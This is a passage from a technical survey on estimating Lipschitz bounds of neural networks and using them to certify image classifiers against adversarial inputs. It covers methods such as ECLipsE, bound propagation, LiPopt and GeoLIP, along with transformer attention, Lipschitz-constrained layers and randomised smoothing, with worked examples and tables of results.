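for every change Δa in the activations that the slope limits allow. This gives one LMI per block. For the block x − 2·ReLU(x), this LMI gives the exact bound of 1, so ten such blocks in a row also have a bound of 1. Adding the branches' bounds in each block would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for all ten. ECLipsE does not cover skip connections, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave them to future work.

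*Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* addresses width by cutting a convolutional block into smaller ones, both between layers and across the image. Cutting across the image works because each patch of the output depends only on a somewhat larger patch of the input. If the map to output patch p has Lipschitz bound Lₚ, then

‖Δf‖² ≤ Σₚ Lₚ²‖Δxₚ‖²,

where Δxₚ is the change in the input patch that p depends on. The input patches overlap, so some pixels count more than once. A valid squared bound for the whole block is the largest total of Lₚ² over the patches that share a pixel. With two overlapping patches that each have a bound of 5, this gives √(25 + 25) ≈ 7.1. Smaller patches make the programs cheaper but increase the overlap, which loosens the bound. The patches can run in parallel, and since LipSDP ignores biases and the filter is the same everywhere, patches of equal size away from the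 image's edge all need the same program.

### Largest networks

The next table lists the largest networks for which the experiments discussed so far give a time or a clear result. Times from different papers can't be compared directly because the hardware differs too much.

| Method | Network | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron, whole network | 1 hidden layer of 3,000 neurons | 735 s | 9-core computer, 16 GB |
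| LipSDP-Neuron, split | 500 hidden layers of 100 | 708 s | 9-core computer, 16 GB |
| Chordal-LipSDP | 49 hidden layers of 50 | Plotted only | 28-core computer, 125 GB |
| ECLipsE | 49 hidden layers of 200 | 1,387 s | 12-core laptop, 16 GB |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 49 hidden layers of 1,000 | 16 s | 12-core laptop, 16 GB |
| Closed-form bounds of 2025 | 5,000 hidden layers of 50 | Under an hour | Laptop, 16 GB |
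| LipDiff, whole network | CIFAR-10 classifier, 22,529 rows | 2,777 s | Four A100 processors |
| LipDiff, split | AlexNet | Not listed | Four A100 processors |

The network with 5,000 layers comes from the 2026 feedback experiments, where ECLipsE took more than an hour and LipDiff ran out of memory. AlexNet is the only network in the table trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. To bound AlexNet with LipDiff, Wang, Hu and colleagues split the network into sub-networks and multiplied their bounds, as Fazlyab and colleagues had done in 2019. The result was still 73% below the product bound.

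## What changes for a limited input region or another norm?

LipSDP, ECLipsE and LipDiff ignore the biases, so none of them can return a bound below the formal Lipschitz constant. A bound for a limited input region can be smaller, because the region and the biases together determine which values can reach each neuron. A tanh neuron that receives only a narrow range of values has a narrow range of slopes. A ReLU neuron whose input never changes sign is linear on the whole region, with slope 0 or 1.

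In the small tanh network, let x lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The first neuron's input, −x − 1, then lies between −1.2 and −0.8, and the second neuron's input, −x + 1, lies between 0.8 and 1.2. On both intervals, the slope of tanh is between 0.305 and 0.559. The network's slope is the difference between the two neurons' slopes, so its size is at most 0.559 − 0.305 = 0.254. This is the exact local Lipschitz constant, because the neurons have these slopes at x = 0.2. LipSDP's global bound of 1 is about four times as large.

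Local bounds can also tighten a global bound. The next table lists bounds on the small network's slope, computed in the same way, for five intervals that make up the positive half of the line. The negative half is symmetric.

| Interval for x | Bound on the slope's size |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.606 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.929 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 0.957 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 0.913 |
| Above 1.5 | 0.786 |

The largest entry, 0.957, is a valid bound for all inputs. It is below the formal constant of 1 and 2.5% above the true constant of 0.9335. Finer intervals would bring it closer to the true constant. However, like a sampling grid, this approach is practical only when the network has very few inputs.

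### Propagating bounds through the Jacobian

For larger networks, software has to find the ranges. The 2019 algorithm RecurJac finds ranges for the entries of the Jacobian. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) generalise it and tighten its bounds in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*.

Their method first bounds the input to every neuron. It encloses each activation between two straight lines over the neuron's input interval. For example, if a ReLU's input t lies between −1 and 3, the upper line is ¾(t + 1). Substituting these lines layer by layer encloses each neuron's input between two linear functions of x, whose extremes over a box are easy to compute.

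A second pass follows the chain rule from the output back to the input. At each hidden layer, it multiplies every entry J of the current Jacobian by the slope d of the corresponding neuron. If the region fixes d at 0 or 1, this step is linear. Otherwise both J and d can vary, and the method needs linear bounds on their product. If J is never negative, Jd lies between 0 and J. The difficult case is when J can have either sign, so that it lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. RecurJac then uses only L ≤ Jd ≤ U, while Shi and colleagues use two slanted lines:

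L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ Jd ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

They prove that no other pair of linear bounds is tighter.

The slanted lines help because they preserve the dependence of Jd on J. Suppose an entry of the gradient is Jd − J, with J between −1 and 1. This equals −J(1 − d), so its size is at most 1. RecurJac treats Jd as a separate number between −1 and 1 and gets a bound of 2. The slanted upper line gives Jd ≤ (J + 1)/2, so Jd − J ≤ (1 − J)/2 ≤ 1. The lower line similarly gives Jd − J ≥ −1, so the bound of 1 is exact.

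Shi and colleagues compute ℓ∞ constants, which bound how much any output can change when every input changes by at most a given amount. The table shows these constants averaged over 100 test images per dataset. The first column of bounds gives the product of the layers' ℓ∞ norms. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
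| Digits, 2 hidden layers | 3,257 | 1,091 (0.2 s) | 688 (5 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 (115 s) | 5,473 (8 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million (30 s) |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,000 | 25,100 (137 s) |

RecurJac's original software could not handle the last two networks, so Shi and colleagues reimplemented its looser bounds in their own program. Their improvement grows with network size, but even a much tighter bound can be too loose to be useful. With a constant of 1.05 million, changing every pixel by one brightness level out of 255 could move an output by about 4,100, far more than the usual gap between two class scores.

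Bounds on individual Jacobian entries can also show that an output always rises with an input, which is true if the corresponding entry is positive throughout the region. Shi and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts whether a person has a high income. They let one feature vary over its full range in the data and kept the others fixed. For 98 of 100 people, they proved that the score for high income rises with weekly working hours. For age, they proved this for 40 people, compared with 32 using RecurJac.

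### Branching on neurons

When time allows, Shi and colleagues tighten their bound with branch and bound. They choose a ReLU neuron that could be on or off within the region and treat the two cases separately. The neuron is linear in each case, which tightens the bounds. They then split the cases with the largest bounds again, choosing each neuron by estimating how much the slanted lines loosen the bound there. The largest bound among the remaining cases is valid at every stage, so the user can stop at any time.

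On the digit network with two hidden layers, a minute of branching lowered the average bound from 688 to 397. On the convolutional digit network, it lowered the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459, probably because that network has too many undecided neurons for a few splits to matter.

In a smaller test, on a network with 16 inputs and 32 neurons per hidden layer, the exact algorithm LipMIP gave 12.13, while the bound propagation method of Shi and colleagues gave 12.28 before any branching. With 128 neurons per layer, LipMIP had only reached a bound of 457 after 1,000 seconds, worse than the 49 from multiplying the layers' norms. Bound propagation gave 35.7 in 7 seconds, and a minute of branching lowered this to 28.7.

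LipBaB, an earlier algorithm, combines branching with simpler interval bounds and computes the exact constant if it runs to the end. It also found 12.13 on the smallest network but had reached only 73.7 on the largest after a minute. The quality of the bound on each branch therefore matters as much as the branching.

### ECLipsE-Gen-Local

For the ℓ2 norm, Xu and Sivaranjani combine local slope ranges with the layer-by-layer elimination of ECLipsE. Their algorithm, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, takes a ball of radius r around a chosen input and carries out three steps at each hidden layer:

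1. It bounds how far each neuron's input can move. The recursion's matrix Fₖ = Wₖ₋₁Mₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖ₋₁ᵀ already contains this information. The square root of its i-th diagonal entry is a Lipschitz bound for the map from the network's input to the input of neuron i. The neuron's input therefore stays within r times this number of its value at the centre of the ball.
2. It finds the smallest and largest slopes of the activation on that interval.
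3. It chooses the layer's multipliers using these slopes, then computes the matrix for the next layer.

The intervals for a layer depend only on earlier layers, so one pass is enough.

For the small network with r = 0.2, both diagonal entries of F₁ are 1, which gives the intervals and slopes found above. These help the semidefinite program because each slope equals 0.432 + 0.127e for some e between −1 and 1, and the constant part cancels since W₁W₀ = 0. The rest contributes at most 0.127 · √2 · √2 = 0.254, which is the exact local constant.

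The algorithm has three variants. "Acc" allows one multiplier per neuron and "Fast" one per layer, and both solve a small semidefinite program at each layer. "CF" uses a closed formula and is almost instantaneous, but it replaces positive lower slope limits with 0. On the small network, the slopes then range from 0 to 0.559 and nothing cancels. The bound is √2 · 0.559 ≈ 0.79, about three times as large as the other two variants' bound.

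Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope ranges never loosen the bound from the full semidefinite program. But the ranges must be correct, and their printed formula for tanh is wrong when the interval contains zero. It computes the largest slope from the end of the interval nearest to zero, although the slope reaches 1 at zero. For the small network with x between 0.5 and 1.5, the second neuron's input runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The formula gives 0.786 as both the smallest and the largest slope, which leads to a Lipschitz bound of 0.76, below the true local constant of 0.9335 for these values of x. With the correct largest slope of 1, the bound is 0.973.

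### How tight the local bounds become

Xu and Sivaranjani tested how the bound depends on the region by shrinking a ball around a fixed input from radius 5 to 1/3,125. They used a random network with 29 hidden layers of 128 neurons and leaky ReLU activations with slope 0.01 for negative inputs. The product bound for this network is 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, a lower bound on the local constant, is 0.0015. The bound from Acc dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25 and the one from Fast at 1/125. For the smallest balls, both came close to the Jacobian norm.

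The agreement can be this close because the network is piecewise linear. Once the algorithm proves that no neuron switches within the ball, every layer is affine there, and the norm of the product of their matrices is the exact local constant. The algorithm's intervals are wider than the true ranges, so this proof may require a ball much smaller than the linear piece around it. For a smooth activation such as tanh, the slopes always vary a little, so the bound approaches the Jacobian norm gradually as the ball shrinks.

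Some of the reported gains are less informative. On random networks with 39 hidden layers of 100 neurons, Acc's bound was more than 10⁷ times smaller than LipSDP-Neuron's, and with 59 hidden layers of 120 neurons it was more than 10⁹ times smaller. But Acc's bound covered only a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP's covered all inputs. LipSDP also had to split the network and multiply the bounds of the parts, because the full program would have exceeded the one-hour time limit. The gains therefore reflect both the smaller region and the loss from splitting, and most of the gain occurs where the network is very flat.

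A more realistic figure comes from a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained with a penalty on the size of its Jacobian. The local bounds from Fast gave an average certified radius 6.14 times larger than the product bound of 236 did. A global semidefinite bound, which the comparison leaves out, might also achieve part of this gain. A local bound cannot certify a radius beyond its region, and a larger region usually loosens the bound. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore computed bounds for eight radii between 1/256 and 1/2.

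### What it costs to convert an ℓ2 bound

The ℓ2 norm measures the total size of a change, but users often want to allow a small change in every input at once. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 · √784 = 2.8. In general, with d inputs,

‖Δx‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖Δx‖∞.

Multiplying an ℓ2 Lipschitz bound by √d, where d is the number of input values, gives a valid ℓ∞ bound. This factor is 28 for the digit images, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

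The accuracy of converting an ℓ2 bound to an ℓ∞ bound depends on the gradient. For a network with one output, the ℓ∞ constant is the largest ℓ1 norm (sum of absolute values) of the gradient. If all 784 entries of the gradient have the same absolute value, its ℓ1 norm is 28 times its ℓ2 norm, and the conversion is exact. If the output depends on a single pixel, the two norms are equal, and the converted bound is 28 times too large.

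### LiPopt

Rolland, Latorre and Cevher introduce LiPopt in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*. LiPopt avoids the conversion by writing the gradient's norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, as the largest value of the polynomial t₁g₁ + ⋯ + t_d g_d, where g is the gradient and each tⱼ lies between −1 and 1. By the chain rule, each gⱼ is a sum of products of weights and slopes, with one slope from each hidden layer. If the slopes may also vary freely between 0 and 1, the polynomial's largest value is the formal ℓ∞ constant.

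For the small network, the polynomial is t(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two neurons. LiPopt's linear program looks for a proof that the polynomial never exceeds some number, in the form of a sum of products that cannot be negative. Here, such a proof is

1 − t(s₁ − s₂) = ½(1 + t)[(1 − s₁) + s₂] + ½(1 − t)[s₁ + (1 − s₂)].

Every factor on the right is non-negative for the allowed values of t, s₁ and s₂, so the polynomial is at most 1. The unknowns of the linear program are the number it minimises and the non-negative coefficients of the products.

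Allowing products of more factors gives a hierarchy of larger programs with tighter bounds. Semidefinite programs can replace the linear ones. The degree of the products must be allowed to reach at least the number of weight matrices, because the polynomial itself has that degree. The number of possible products grows very quickly with the degree, so Rolland and colleagues use the network's missing connections to rule out many of them. Two slopes appear in the same term only if a path of non-zero weights passes through both neurons. This helps most with convolutional networks and with pruned networks, which have had many of their weights removed.

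Fully connected networks have few missing connections. In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared LiPopt with their own program, GeoLIP, and estimated that running LiPopt at degree 3 would take at least 200 hours for a network with a single hidden layer of 8 neurons. They could therefore run it only at degree 2, which is too low for networks with two or more hidden layers.

### GeoLIP and its guarantee

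GeoLIP takes the relaxation that is dual to LipSDP in the ℓ2 norm and applies it to the ℓ∞ norm. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, unit vectors now represent the signs of the inputs as well as the on/off states of the neurons.

Grothendieck's inequality guarantees that this estimate is at most K times the formal ℓ∞ constant, where K is Grothendieck's constant, whose exact value is unknown but is below 1.783. This guarantee covers only networks with one hidden layer. If the unique games conjecture, a standard assumption in complexity theory, is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor for the underlying matrix problem.

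For deeper networks, GeoLIP uses a program similar to LipSDP. It keeps the inequalities for the neurons but replaces the single limit on ‖Δx‖₂ with a separate inequality for each input, Δxⱼ² ≤ 1, each with its own multiplier. The bound remains valid, but Wang and colleagues do not prove an approximation factor for it.

Both programs were tested on digit classifiers. The sampled values are the largest gradient norms found among 200,000 random points, and the times are averages per output.

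| Hidden layers × neurons | Sampled | GeoLIP | LiPopt | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 175 | 185 (28 s) | 259 (1,572 s) | 579 |
| 1 × 256 | 307 | 425 (976 s) | 1,012 (2,690 s) | 2,697 |
| 7 × 64 | 1,131 | 8,327 (330 s) | – | 82 million |

For the network with 16 neurons, trying every on/off combination gave 175.24, the same as the sampled value. The true and formal constants therefore agree to that precision, and GeoLIP's bound is 5.7% above them. With seven hidden layers, GeoLIP's bound is almost 10,000 times smaller than the product of the norms but still 7.4 times the largest sampled gradient.

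### Attention layers

A transformer's input is a sequence of vectors called tokens, which represent pieces of text or patches of an image. An attention layer multiplies each token by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The output for each token is a weighted average of the values. To get the weights in this average, the layer takes the inner products of that token's query with all the keys, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to 1.

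Two one-dimensional tokens are enough to show why standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Let all three weight matrices be 1, and let the tokens be 0 and a. The first token's query is 0, so both tokens receive weight ½. Differentiating the first output with respect to the first token gives

½ + a²/4.

This is 25.5 for a = 10 and about 2,500 for a = 100, so no finite constant covers every a. The growth comes from multiplying tokens by one another, not from the softmax function. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in every ℓp norm.

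One solution is to limit the inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) restates an earlier result that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when all tokens lie in a ball of a given radius. This assumption is reasonable for text because a model has a finite vocabulary. But the example shows that the constant can grow with the square of the radius.

The attention weights at a given input also affect the sensitivity. In the example, a²/4 is the variance of the two values under equal weights. If one token had 99% of the weight, the variance would be about a²/100. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound for attention that depends on these weights.

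The other solution is to change the layer. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed for certification, early attempts replaced the inner product of query and key with the negative squared distance between them. This makes the layer Lipschitz, but the bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. The later LipsFormer uses scaled cosine similarity instead and also replaces layer normalisation, whose sensitivity is unbounded when a token's entries are almost equal.

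*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that the attention operation has a Lipschitz bound of

max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the sizes of the queries, keys and values. The bound is 1 if all three sizes are 1, and 100 if they are all 10. The same input produces the queries, keys and values, so their sensitivities add up to 3, and the design divides the output by 3 to compensate.

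Combining the layers' bounds then gives a bound for the whole transformer, with the usual loss of accuracy. A transformer with 12 blocks has 24 residual connections of the form x + g(x). Even if every branch g has a Lipschitz bound of 1, each connection doubles the overall bound, which reaches about 17 million. Multiplying each branch by 1/24 would lower the overall bound to 2.7, but every layer could then change its input only slightly.

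*Lipschitz Thinking* found no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. It concludes that Lipschitz transformers are currently better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

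## What does a bound guarantee against adversarial inputs?

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly to change the prediction, usually to a wrong class. A Lipschitz bound can prove that no alteration smaller than the certified radius changes the prediction.

### From a bound to a certified radius

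Suppose the leading class is ahead of a rival by a gap g. A change δ in the input moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖. A movement of a given length reduces the gap most when the leading score falls and the rival score rises by the same amount t. That movement has length √2·t and reduces the gap by 2t, which is √2 times its length. The prediction is therefore safe as long as √2·L‖δ‖ is less than g, and the certified radius is

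r = g / (√2·L),

where g is the gap between the two highest scores. With a gap of 1, L = 1 certifies a radius of 0.71 and L = 2 only 0.35. Any valid Lipschitz bound can take the place of L. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't help, because it also multiplies L by 10.

A classifier with two classes can use the sign of a single score f(x). The radius is then |f(x)|/L, without the factor √2. The small tanh network, for example, is positive between about −1.53 and 1.53 and negative elsewhere. At x = 0 its score is 1.023, which gives these radii:

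| Value used for L | Certified radius at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| Product bound, 2 | 0.51 |
| LipSDP, 1 | 1.02 |
| True constant, 0.9335 | 1.10 |

LipSDP doubles the radius that the product bound certifies. But even the true Lipschitz constant certifies only 72% of the actual distance to the decision boundary, which is 1.53, because the formula uses the score's steepest rate of decrease for the whole distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes networks designed to avoid this gap by making the score approximate the distance to the boundary.

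An invalid bound is much worse than a loose one. LipSDP-Network would accept 0.001 as a bound for this network, and the formula would then certify a radius of 1,023.

### Bounding the difference between two scores

The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which the network's most sensitive direction is also the one that closes the gap, but often these directions differ. For example, if the scores are 10x₁ + x₂ and 10x₁ − x₂, changing x₁ changes both scores equally, so the gap stays the same. The Lipschitz constant of the pair is √200 ≈ 14.1, so the formula divides the gap by √2 × √200 = 20. The difference between the scores is 2x₂, whose constant is 2, so bounding it directly gives a radius ten times larger.

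With the product bound or LipSDP, this only requires replacing the last weight matrix with the difference between two of its rows. The result is at most √2 times the bound for the whole network. In 2023, Fazlyab and colleagues measured the gain on convolutional networks they had trained for robustness. The table gives averages over all pairs of classes.

| Dataset | √2 times the bound for all scores | Sum of the two scores' bounds | Bound on the difference |
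|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 420 | 213 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.4 | 18.3 | 11.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 60.4 | 14.8 | 9.5 |

They computed these bounds with a fast recursion called LipLT. For plain feedforward networks with activation slopes between 0 and 1, LipLT gives the same value as the Combettes–Pesquet bound. LipLT also covers residual layers. On the MNIST network, the product bound certified barely 1% of the test images at a radius of 1.58, while LipLT certified 63%.

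The number of pairwise differences grows with the square of the number of classes, from 45 for ten classes to 499,500 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only changes up to a given radius, measured in a given norm. Papers on CIFAR-10 often use an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, where 255 is the full range of brightness. Within this radius, an attacker can change one of an image's 3,072 values by 36 brightness levels, or all of them by 0.65 levels each. Moving the whole image sideways by one pixel can far exceed the radius. When it does, the certificate does not cover the change, even though a person would hardly notice it.

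A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is right. If a network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate proves that it will make the same mistake for all images within the certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as a given value.

A small certified radius does not prove that an attack exists. In the 2023 experiments, an ordinarily trained MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 0.0% at radius 1.58, but it still classified 45.4% of the images correctly under PGD, an attack that follows the gradient to find a harmful change. A stronger attack might have succeeded on more images, so the true share of robust images is between 0% and 45.4%.

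### Why ordinary networks get small certificates

In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues used LipSDP to certify MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 20 neurons, all with a test accuracy of 97%. They compared ordinary training with two robust methods, one that trains on images altered by PGD and one that minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. Both robust methods lowered the Lipschitz bound, and the bounds gave non-trivial certified radii for the robustly trained networks.

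These results appeared only as histograms, with radii in the ℓ∞ norm. In a related test on networks with 50 hidden neurons, stronger robust training eventually reduced accuracy while the Lipschitz bound fell.

On larger networks without robust training, certificates are often useless. The 2023 experiments found a certified accuracy of 0.0% for ordinary networks on all three datasets. This is partly because the bounds are loose. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* gives the example of two neurons in sequence, y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The second neuron always outputs 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product bound is a million.

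Unevenly scaled neurons also inflate the product bound. On an MNIST network of width 100, the product bound was 26.8 and ECLipsE's bound was 17.9. Neurons can be rescaled without changing the network's function, and searching for the best rescaling lowered the product bound to 21.9, more than half of ECLipsE's improvement. The search took 31 seconds, while ECLipsE took almost five minutes.

A tighter bound cannot help if the network really is sensitive. *Lipschitz Thinking* shows a CIFAR-10 image for which ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, has a gap of 10.2. The gap shrinks to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the score difference has a Lipschitz constant of at least 146, and no valid method could certify a radius above 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image, although its gap is only about 0.34 by the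 formula.

Ordinary training does not penalize this sensitivity. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, rewards a large gap between the scores, and a network can widen that gap by magnifying all differences between its inputs.

### Training with a Lipschitz bound

Pauli and colleagues add LipSDP's bound to the training objective. Their method minimises

loss + μL²,

where a larger μ puts more weight on robustness. It keeps two copies of the weights. Gradient steps improve the loss on one copy, a semidefinite program lowers L for the other, and a penalty pulls the two together. The method can also hold L at a chosen value instead of minimising it. The bound then holds at every step, but only for the copy that comes from the semidefinite program, so that is the copy to deploy. A stricter limit usually worsens the fit to the data. The method also has to solve a semidefinite program in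 every round, which rules out large networks.

Methods for larger networks use bounds that need less computation and include the certified radius in the training loss. GloRo, short for "globally robust", adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, where ε is the desired radius. The top real class beats the artificial one exactly when the formula certifies the radius ε. Suppose the two highest scores are 3 and 1, and ε = 1. If L = 1, the artificial score is 2.41, so the prediction is certified. If L = 2, it is 3.83, and the classifier abstains. Ordinary training on the extended set of classes rewards certified predictions.

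Fazlyab and colleagues' 2023 method instead penalises small certified radii directly, using a separate LipLT bound for each pair of classes. The next table compares it with GloRo on networks of similar size. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Ordinary | 99.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 |
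| | GloRo | 92.9 | 68.9 | 50.1 |
| | Radius penalty | 96.3 | 88.0 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Ordinary | 87.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| | GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| | Radius penalty | 74.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | Ordinary | 35.9 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| | GloRo | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 |
| | Radius penalty | 24.0 | 23.0 | 18.0 |

True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and training for certificates also narrows this range. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 32.5 points for the ordinary network and about 8 for the network trained with the radius penalty. On TinyImageNet, Fazlyab and colleagues describe their result as on par with the state of the art, but GloRo does better in every column.

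### Layers with a constant of at most 1

Another approach is to build every layer so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, whatever its parameter values. The product bound for the whole network is then 1.

Many designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I and therefore preserve the length of every vector, since ‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = ‖v‖². The product bound is only slightly loose for these designs, because the weight matrices never stretch one direction more than another. Keeping a matrix orthogonal is difficult because training changes it. Parseval networks, an early design, add a penalty for departures from orthogonality, which brings the matrices close to orthogonal but does not guarantee exact orthogonality.

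The Cayley transform gives an exact solution. As Luo and colleagues explain, it starts from a matrix B with Bᵀ = −B and computes

(I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹,

which is always orthogonal. For a two-by-two matrix B with rows (0, −s) and (s, 0), the result is a rotation by the angle 2·arctan(s/2). Setting s = 2 gives a rotation of 90 degrees. Training can change s freely and the layer always stays a rotation, although no finite s reaches 180 degrees.

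LipSDP's inequality for single neurons leads to a different kind of layer. Consider

h(x) = x − WᵀTφ(Wx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers and φ has slopes between 0 and 1. Write Δa for the change in the neurons' outputs. Then

‖Δh‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 2ΔaᵀTWΔx + ΔaᵀTWWᵀTΔa.

By the inequality, ΔaᵀTWΔx is at least ΔaᵀTΔa. The last two terms therefore add up to at most zero whenever

WWᵀ ⪯ 2T⁻¹,

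and the layer's Lipschitz constant is then at most 1. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL, satisfies this condition with a formula. In its simplest form, it sets each entry of T to 2 divided by the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of WWᵀ. By Gershgorin's theorem, this choice always works, so training needs no semidefinite solver. With one neuron and W = 1, the formula gives T = 2 and the layer x − 2·ReLU(x).

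The Sandwich layer builds LipSDP's constraint for several layers into the weights, but does not allow skip connections. AOL ("almost-orthogonal layer") uses row sums in a similar way to SLL to rescale an ordinary weight matrix.

A network of layers with Lipschitz constant 1 can still have tiny gaps between its scores, and therefore tiny certified radii. The training loss therefore has to penalize small gaps, for example by subtracting √2·ε from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy.

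### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Two recent designs lead on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), uses orthogonal convolutions. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales a larger network of the same name to two billion parameters.

LipNeXt avoids both the Cayley transform and convolutions. Each training step multiplies an orthogonal matrix by another matrix that is orthogonal up to a small error, and a correction after every pass through the data removes the accumulated error. The network shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction to combine information from different parts of an image. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a filter on a single channel preserves all lengths only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The theorem holds when the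 filter is no larger than about half the image, but its statement omits this condition. For example, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves lengths on a ring of three pixels but is not a shift. The small filters common in image networks meet the condition.

The next table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm. "Extra images" means the training set also included images from a diffusion model.

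| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

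The extra images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 8 to 12 points. LipNeXt leads BRONet by only one to three points, although its network is more than seven times as large. *LipShiFT* (2025), a vision transformer based on shifts, reached 65.2% certified accuracy at 36/255 with extra images, far below both.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt with two billion parameters had an accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 3 points over earlier work at this radius, but that comparison leaves out BRONet's best result, a certified accuracy of 40.7% with extra images and only 86 million parameters. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt had an ordinary accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% certified for the earlier LiResNet. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a colour image of 224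 × 224 pixels, even this larger radius allows a change of only about 0.66 brightness levels in every value.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier without looking inside it. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and predicts the class that the classifier returns most often. If the two most frequent classes have probabilities p and q under noise with standard deviation σ, the ℓ2 certified radius is

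(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

*Lipschitz Thinking* points out that randomized smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate. Averaging over noise smooths the class probabilities, so that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. This holds for every base classifier, however sensitive, so there is no need to bound the network's own constant. But the certificate applies to the vote under noise, not to the original network's prediction.

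The software must estimate p and q by sampling, which takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image, while a Lipschitz certificate takes one. Sampling also leaves a small chance of certifying a radius that is too large. This chance is usually below 0.1% according to Hu and colleagues, who consider even that too high for security-critical uses. They chose the radius of 1 on ImageNet because papers on smoothing often use it, but they compare the two approaches only in words, so their results do not show which one certifies more images.

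Lipschitz certificates avoid sampling errors but can still fail because of faulty software. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference implementation while building a formally verified certifier. In one demonstration, the flawed software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. The power method creates a similar risk because it can underestimate the spectral norm. Gram iteration avoids this by giving an upper bound. Rounding errors can also push a layer's constant slightly above 1 when a network is trained in low precision, as LipNeXt is.

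### Dedicated verifiers

A verifier checks one input and one radius at a time, and can use the biases and the activation pattern near that input. A complete verifier either proves that the prediction is safe or returns a counterexample, but this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Faster verifiers relax the problem and sometimes return no answer.

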